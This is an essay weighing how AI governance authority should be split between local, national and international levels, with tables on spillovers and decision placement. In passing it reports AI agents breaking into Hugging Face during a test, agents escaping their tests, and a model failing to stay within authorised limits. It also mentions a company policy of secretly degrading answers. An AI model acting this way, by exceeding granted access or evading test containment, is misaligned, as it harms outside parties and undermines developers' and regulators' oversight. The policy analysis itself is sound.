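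Bostrom argues that stopping all invention would be unrealistic and disastrous, and that changing people's motives wouldn't achieve much. He suggests that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk of it by only 5% or 10%, because the remaining half could be more than enough to cause it. He has more hope for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but a delay doesn't help for long if nobody finds a defence.

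For the last step, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a device that continuously films and records them. Software scans the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. At about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one country that refused to take part could endanger all the others. A government might have only hours or days of warning, which is too little time to build such a system. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused, though he accepts that even this would make oppression more likely.

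He himself says that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology captured it, no rival country would be left to show that another way of life was possible, so a system built to prevent one permanent catastrophe could cause another.

The choice depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose worldwide surveillance cut the chance of devastation this century from 10% to 2%, but had a 5% chance of producing a permanent tyranny. The surveillance would be worth having only if the tyranny were less than 1.6 times as bad as the devastation. If the chance of tyranny were 20%, it would have to be less than 0.4 times as bad.

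In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok disputes the fourth step. He argues that dangerous inventions usually have several possible antidotes. For example, cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could defend against an engineered disease without anyone filming the public. He wants many people to invent things quickly, so that the antidote arrives before the danger or soon after it. This depends on the antidote reaching everybody who needs it in time. One person can publish the recipe for a virus in an afternoon, but producing a vaccine and getting it to billions of people takes much longer.

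Tabarrok also warns that rules may stop the wrong people. A ban on a cheaper way of enriching uranium would bind companies such as GE and Hitachi, which want it for power stations, more than North Korea. This is a good argument against weak international rules, but it might not apply to a central authority strong enough to enforce them everywhere. In a discussion of the post, Tabarrok conceded that Bostrom offers one reason for surveillance, not a final verdict, though he still thinks mass surveillance would not give the protection Bostrom expects.

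Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that harsh control could create the people it is meant to stop. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after Chinese revolutionaries beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence about how many people a surveillance state would radicalise. Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that researchers can avoid the dangerous ones. A map would help with dangers foreseeable from existing knowledge, but somebody would still have to persuade every laboratory to follow it.

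There are options between the Panopticon and no control. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody needs to own a DNA synthesis machine, and that some biology laboratories could check their staff's backgrounds. Such measures centralise a single dangerous step without controlling the rest of life. Most proposals for frontier AI are closer to these measures than to the Panopticon, because they concern a few developers and very large computing centres, which are easier to find than a person with glass and a battery. These proposals stop working once the dangerous capability runs on ordinary hardware.

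### Did AI companies hold back in 2026?

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The race table predicts this, because a company loses less ground by testing when no rival is close behind. But at most one company can have a significant lead over all the others, so if every company adopted the same condition, at most one would pause.

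Companies did stop on their own, however, when something had already gone wrong. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). A simple race model doesn't predict these decisions. One likely reason for them is that a company whose agents attack outsiders faces lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so it suffers some of the harm its haste causes. It has less reason to hold back when the harm would fall almost entirely on other people.

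Amodei tried to turn separate pauses into a joint one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to control its pace and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models. The companies agreed first on the step that does a company little harm if its rivals don't follow. Slowing down alone would do it much more harm, and Amodei's later call for legislation on pace suggests that he doesn't expect promises to be enough.

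The White House accord of 29 September covers safety checks but not the speed of AI development. In the one-page accord, the companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to prevent them from hacking into other systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard reports that they will also meet regularly to agree on standards. Those meetings could spread good methods, which helps when one company's discovery is enough to solve a problem for everyone. They help less with a weakest-link problem, because the accord has no legal penalty for a careless signatory and doesn't cover developers that never signed. In December the signatories agreed on deadlines that make the promises easier to check, but the promises are still voluntary.

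Rivalry between countries is harder to manage, since no government stands above them. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Such a channel can stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't commit either side to slow down. Bostrom points out that decades of negotiation during the Cold War produced only limited disarmament, even though both powers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger.

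Open-weight models limit what even a successful agreement among the leading companies could achieve. In 2026 they trail the best closed models by an average of roughly four months across many tests, so a capability that worried officials in June would be downloadable by about October. The delay for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. The leading closed model was still ahead in late September, scoring 58 on a general index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its best open-weight model.

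If the closed companies stopped, their open-weight competitors might not catch up in exactly four months, because some developers train their systems on the leaders' answers. In mid-2026 Anthropic drew criticism for a policy that allowed it to secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be doing this, and it reversed the policy. Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the episode showed a company acting as though it governed the technology. He wants a well-funded research commons, with access to advanced models and large computers, so that independent scientists can find mistakes without joining a closed laboratory. The commons would put more people to work on safety research, where one success can benefit everybody. But it would also create another place from which a dangerous model could leak, and it wouldn't slow any of the companies.

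### Building defences faster

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, sees the spread of powerful technology as a reason to strengthen defences. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he called this approach *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. He wants inventors to focus on tools that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, and that work without a central controller. His examples include air filters, faster vaccines, more secure software and Community Notes.

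If a closed model can find flaws in hospital software, its developer can let the software's makers use it first. The lag then gives them about four months to repair the flaws before anyone can download a comparable model. If they repair 98% of 50,000 hospital systems in that time, a thousand remain open to attack. The total damage falls by about 98%, which is a great success for most kinds of crime, but not for attacks where breaking into any one of the thousand is enough to cause a disaster.

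Defensive acceleration would not stop an attack for which nobody has found a defence, or an AI system that escapes its developers' control. Buterin takes these risks seriously, and in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies, and the approval would apply to all of the chips or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured country. The three bodies would share authority, but together they would still have central control over the hardware. Any one of them could also stop every chip by refusing to sign, which makes a mistaken shutdown more likely, just as a single veto can block a useful treaty.

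### Recovering from attacks

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that societies should become more resilient, meaning better at withstanding and recovering from harm. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands because they think such policies would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure.

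Advocates of decentralisation would put many of the defences where attacks arrive. A request for a polite email about an invoice looks the same to a model whether it comes from a company or a fraudster, but an email filter can check the sender's address and where the link leads. These defences also work against fraudsters who use an open-weight model or no AI at all. They don't require AI companies to agree with each other, so a race between those companies doesn't directly undermine them.

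Resilience doesn't prevent the initial harm, and it works only if enough survives to recover. It would help a bank restore its accounts after a cyberattack, but it would do much less about a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people before anyone had a vaccine. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for gradual change is also stronger for ordinary users than for attackers. A hospital may need years to adopt a new system because it has to train staff and protect patients, while a criminal doesn't have to do either. The Hugging Face attack shows how late a developer can learn what its systems are doing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

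### Agents that bargain for people

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks AI could make voluntary agreements much easier to reach. His essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can often settle the harm they do to one another by bargaining, if bargaining takes little enough time and money. Finding everyone affected, negotiating and checking the agreement usually takes too much of both. Krier proposes that each person have an AI agent to do this work.

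For example, a data centre's fans might keep 500 households awake. Each household would pay up to £4 a month for quiet, which is £2,000 in total, and quieter fans cost £1,200 a month. But if each household has to spend £5 worth of its time every month negotiating and checking the deal, nobody will bother. If an agent can do that work for 5p, the deal is worth making. Who pays depends on the law. If the residents have a right to quiet, the company buys the fans, and if the company has a right to make noise, the households pay £2.40 a month each. So Krier's agents still need a state to define people's rights and enforce their agreements.

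Bargaining can fail even when it is quick and easy. A household's agent could falsely claim that its client doesn't mind the noise and leave the neighbours to pay. If the deal needed everybody's consent and each household was 99% likely to agree, all 500 would agree less than 1% of the time. Agents could use a majority vote instead, but then the minority would have to pay for something it had refused. Bargaining also favours people with money, since a poor household may care just as much about sleep but be unable to afford £4.

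Bargaining between agents suits some AI harms better than others. Agents could settle how much a company pays writers to train on their work, because the parties are known and money can compensate the writers. They could not do the same for a pandemic, because no company could pay for hundreds of millions of deaths, most of the victims wouldn't know in advance that they had anything to negotiate, and an agent would have nothing to offer somebody who wants the pandemic to happen.

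## Which decisions belong at which level?

Few people would want the same authority to handle both an engineered pandemic and noise from a data centre. Law and economics each have a rule for choosing the level at which a decision should be made, and by default both rules leave the decision to the people closest to the problem.

### Subsidiarity and Oates's theorem

*Subsidiarity* is the principle that a higher authority should act only when lower ones can't do the job well enough. It comes from Catholic social teaching, and the European Union has written it into its treaties. In policy areas it shares with its member states, the Union may act only if they can't achieve the aim well enough themselves and it could do better because of the action's scale or effects.

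Subsidiarity puts the burden of proof on the centre, but the centre also does much of the judging about whether it has met that burden. If enough national parliaments object to a proposal, the European Commission has to review it but can still go ahead. Of the first three proposals that drew enough objections, it withdrew one and kept two.

In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), the economist Wallace Oates offered a way to weigh local against central provision. His *decentralisation theorem* applies to a service that is no cheaper to provide centrally and has no effects outside the place that provides it. Under these conditions, people are at least as well off when each place provides the amount that is best for it as when every place provides the same amount.

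Suppose two towns, Ashby and Barton, pay inspectors to look for local firms that use AI to run scams. After costs, q days of inspection are worth 2q − q²/2 thousand pounds a month to Ashby, which is highest at 2 days. Barton has more elderly residents, and its figure is 6q − q²/2, which is highest at 6 days. If each town chooses for itself, the total benefit is £20,000 a month. If both towns must have the same number of days, the best choice is 4 each, which gives £16,000.

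Suppose the firms also cheat people in the other town, so that each day of inspection is worth an extra s to the neighbours. Towns that choose for themselves ignore this benefit to their neighbours and stay at 2 and 6 days. A central authority that must set one level for both towns includes the benefit and chooses 4 + s days.

| Benefit to the other town per day (s) | Total if each town chooses | Total with one level for both | Total if each town chooses and receives a grant of s per day |
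| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| 1 | 28 | 25 | 29 |
| 2 | 36 | 36 | 40 |
| 3 | 44 | 49 | 53 |

The first total is 20 + 8s and the second is (4 + s)², so the single level gives the higher total when s is above 2, half the gap between the towns' preferred levels. The more people's tastes differ, the larger the spillover must be to justify one rule for everyone.

The last column leaves out the cost of the grant because the grant only transfers money. It shows that the centre can do better by paying towns for the benefits they bring their neighbours than by making their decisions for them. But the centre has to know s, and a grant is little use against a harm that nobody could pay for.

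### Six lessons from other international bodies

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) asks whether the world needs one central organisation for AI or can manage with many separate ones. It draws six lessons from the history of other international regimes. Two favour a central body, two count against it, and two depend on how governments design it.

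Centralisation has a political advantage, because one body with authority over a whole field can stand up to strong states. AI has no such body. In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but neither can give binding orders. The European Commission has more power over American developers, because it can restrict their access to a large market.

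A central body also saves effort and makes it easier for countries to take part. Poor countries can't send experts to a dozen forums. In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI reported that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent initiatives outside the UN.

But central bodies tend to be slow and brittle. The first round of world trade talks, in 1947, involved 23 countries and took about seven months. The round that began in 1986 involved 123 and took more than seven years. It created the World Trade Organization, whose court of appeal stopped working in 2019 because a single member, the United States, had blocked the appointment of new judges. AI legislation has been slow too. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, but gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026.

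The other argument against a central body is that strict rules put countries off joining, so agreements with many members tend to have weaker rules. The United States, Britain and the EU signed the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, but the treaty lets each government choose how to apply its principles to private companies. The United States and China matter most for frontier AI, but their new dialogue so far commits them to very little.

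*Forum shopping* means taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give you the answer you want. In the 1980s rich countries couldn't get stricter patent rules from the UN's intellectual property agency, so they moved the issue to trade talks, where they had more to bargain with. Both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the United States have done the same. Technology companies asked Congress to override state laws, while people who couldn't get safety rules from Congress went to state legislatures. A central body could stop companies from choosing a lenient regulator, but it would also have stopped people from turning to the states, which is how most American AI safety rules have been made.

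Separate bodies may also adopt policies that work against each other. A 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer led manufacturers to replace banned chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments didn't agree to phase those down until 2016. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, complains of a similar conflict between state laws, some of which require websites to check users' ages and also restrict the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But separate bodies sometimes coordinate on their own. New York's governor brought her state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, closer to California's before she signed it.

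Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They drew their lessons from trade, the environment and other older fields, which are a better guide to what could go wrong with an AI body than to whether it would. They expected fragmentation to last for the time being, as it has, and wanted researchers to watch whether the fragmented institutions were organising themselves or failing. The coordination so far is mostly between governments that already agree, which gives little reason to expect the same between rivals.

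### Who has legal authority over AI in late 2026?

The European Union has divided authority partly by subject. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The AI Office and national authorities share enforcement for some uses of AI, including the ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which began to apply on 2 December (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

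The Commission's first major challenge concerns the AI agents that escaped from their tests in the summer. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said the Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic for December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' answers.

Some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't cover models that are still being tested. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model leaves testing and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This gap in coverage is part of a wider pattern, since a mapping project cited in *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) found that regulators concentrate on the late stages of a system's life, after developers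 have made the main design choices.

In the United States, California has gone furthest. A 2025 law, SB 53, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes in detail:

- AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register from 2029. An auditor can't check its own earlier work, or assign somebody who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the previous year.
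- SB 813 lets auditors apply for a higher, state-approved status as *independent verification organisations*. If somebody sues a company over harm done by its model, a court can take such an audit into account.

Neither law requires developers to get an audit, but in November a panel advising Newsom recommended that the state require independent testing, set safety standards and have the power to limit the use of AI to design AI (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Under the proposal, officials could also order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend the order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom wants legislators to pass a bill before he leaves office in January, but none of this was law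 in early December. Illinois and New York have their own AI laws, SB 315 and the RAISE Act, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The federal government has spent more than a year trying to override such laws (*preemption*). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that would treat some state laws as already preempted. Neither the order nor the proposed statement is a statute (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)), and opponents argue that only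 Congress can preempt state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in Congress, has since moved towards leaving more decisions to the states. It would originally have stopped states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed that it override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her party had just won both houses of Congress, though her Republican co-author hadn't signed on to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

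A federal minimum would prevent a state from using lax rules to attract companies, and would let other states set stricter ones. Companies would still face different rules in different places, and courts would have to decide which laws count as stronger. For example, if a state requires incident reports within 48 hours but keeps them secret, and federal law allows a week but requires that they be published, a court could see either law as protecting people better.

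The National Governors Association proposes a cleaner split, in which Washington would oversee national and international risks and states would govern how people use AI in fields they already supervise (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). This is close to the division that follows from Oates's theorem. It would take away some of the authority California now claims, with good reason. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies in the state, so an order from Sacramento to shut down a model could cut off users in every other state and country, as the order against Fable 5 did. The argument for California acting anyway is that Washington has not done so.

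### Do governments copy what works?

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, defends state AI laws by calling the states "laboratories of democracy", an idea from a 1932 opinion by the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis. The comparison holds only if states try different policies, somebody measures the results, and other governments copy the successes.

States and towns sometimes adopt policies because there is evidence that they work. Craig Volden's *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006) studied changes to a health insurance programme for children and found that states were more likely to imitate other states that had succeeded in insuring poor children. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Their towns were 10 percentage points more likely to send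 such letters.

But governments often copy policies with little regard for results. DellaVigna and Kim (2022) traced more than 700 policies across the American states. In the second half of the twentieth century states mostly followed their neighbours, and since 2000 they have mostly followed states with similar politics. Governments can even ignore their own experiments. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos studied 73 randomised trials of better-worded letters and messages run by 30 American cities. The cities adopted the tested version in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence made little difference. A city was much more likely to adopt a change to a letter it already sent than to start sending a new one.

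AI laws have spread and changed too fast for legislators to learn much from them. New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, before California's SB 53 had taken effect, so it copied that law's text without knowing its results. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. Legislators elsewhere may have learned what companies will fight, but not whether the original law would have protected anyone.

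SB 53 is at least meant to supply the missing measurements. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes it as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policies, by making companies disclose what they do and letting officials check their claims. That evidence will help other states, even those that dislike California's politics. But researchers can't test every policy by comparing states. They can compare schools in two states with different rules on AI tutors, but not two states' rules on releasing a dangerous model, because a release in one affects people in both.

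### Private regulators with public targets

California's plan for licensed verifiers resembles an idea developed by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar on Newsom's panel, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and that companies can't be trusted to regulate themselves. They want governments to decide what regulation should achieve and private bodies to compete over how to achieve it.

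For example, a health ministry might decide that diagnostic systems should miss no more than two cancers in every hundred. It would license several private regulators that could show they can enforce this limit. Each company that sells such a system would have to hire one of them, but could choose which. One regulator might slip old scans with known answers into the daily work, while another followed up patients after a year. If both met the target, the cheaper method would win customers. The ministry would check the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose companies kept missing the target.

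The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose leniency brings a regulator ten extra clients who pay £100,000 each, and that losing its licence would cost it £5 million. Leniency is profitable unless the chance of getting caught is above 20%. That chance may be high for missed cancers, which show up within a few years. It may be low for a catastrophe that is unlikely in any one year, because a lenient regulator could collect fees for a decade before anyone had grounds to complain.

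Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Rif Saurous, who works for the testing organisation METR, told the California Senate that AI auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories.

The California panel proposes that officials consider assigning auditors to companies, and that the state revoke the licences of auditors that lose their independence. Auditors would also have to give regulators their full findings. A trial in Gujarat, India, supports this approach. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how factories there used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random,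 paid them from a central fund and had a sample of the measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show whether assignment alone would be enough.

Assigning auditors also removes an incentive that Hadfield and Clark wanted from a market, because a regulator that companies can't choose gains nothing by finding a cheaper method. The state could keep some competition by giving more work to the bodies whose past findings proved most accurate. That again requires measurable results, so regulatory markets suit hospitals much better than they suit the rarest and worst risks.

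### Four decisions and where to place them

The placings below apply these rules to four decisions. They are judgements, and somebody who weighs the risks differently could reasonably move them.

| Decision | Who suffers from a mistake | Can anyone reverse it? | Main authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which AI tutor a school uses | Its own pupils | Usually, by the next term | The school, within national rules |
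| Whether a hospital uses a diagnostic system | Its own patients | The hospital can switch it off, but too late for some patients | A national regulator for approval, the hospital for use |
| Whether to release a model with dangerous biological skills | People anywhere | Not once its parameters are public | National governments under a common international limit |
| How fast to train frontier models | People anywhere | Only partly | The few governments that host the leading developers |

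A school should choose its own AI tutor, because parents and teachers disagree about how much children should learn from a machine, and teachers can see whether their pupils are learning. But few schools could tell whether a tutor is safe or what its supplier does with pupils' data, and a seven-year-old can't switch to another one. National or state rules should therefore determine which tutors schools may choose from. California has started to do this for companion chatbots, which children also use. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes a law that will require the chatbots' operators to have independent child safety audits.

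A national regulator should test once, for all hospitals, whether a diagnostic system can recognise a disease at all, because this is expensive to find out and the answer is much the same everywhere. Whether the system works on a particular hospital's patients and equipment should be tested locally, because the result can be surprising. In 2021, Wong and colleagues checked a widely sold system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and was much less accurate than its developer had reported.

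A small hospital might not notice such a fault. If it sees 100 cancers a year, a system that misses 2% of them will miss four or more in about one year in seven by chance, and a system that misses 4% will miss four in a typical year. If fifty such hospitals pooled their records, they would expect 100 misses a year from the first system and 200 from the second. Hospitals should therefore have to report their results to a shared register, which the national regulator or a professional body could run.

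The decision to release a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon belongs at the highest level that can enforce it, which for now is national governments. If each government decides alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, so they should agree on a common limit and require a second country's regulator to confirm that a model is below it. The agreement would matter most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

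The worst drawback of placing the decision at this level is that it gives governments the kind of power the United States used against Fable 5. A government could use that power to punish a company it dislikes, and a mistaken refusal could keep a useful tool from vaccine developers. Some of the limits in California's shutdown proposal would help. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works, lift the order when the danger has passed and answer to a court. Approved laboratories could also get supervised access to a model that the public can't have. None of this would bind a country that stayed out of the agreement, and one such country could be enough to undermine it.

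Decisions about the pace of frontier training can't be left to a company, a state or perhaps even a single country, because whoever slows down alone may fall behind. California could limit how its companies use AI to build AI, but not what developers in China do. The breadth and depth problem suggests starting with the few governments that host the leading developers, above all the United States and China, and adding others later. A treaty among those few would leave most of the world's people without a vote on a decision that affects them all. Compliance would also be very hard to check, and the treaty would give the two strongest powers a reason to protect their lead together.

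Those objections are serious enough that governments should begin with steps that are useful even if no treaty follows. The California panel recommends requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. A single state can require this of companies in its jurisdiction, and any later agreement on the pace of development would need the same figures.
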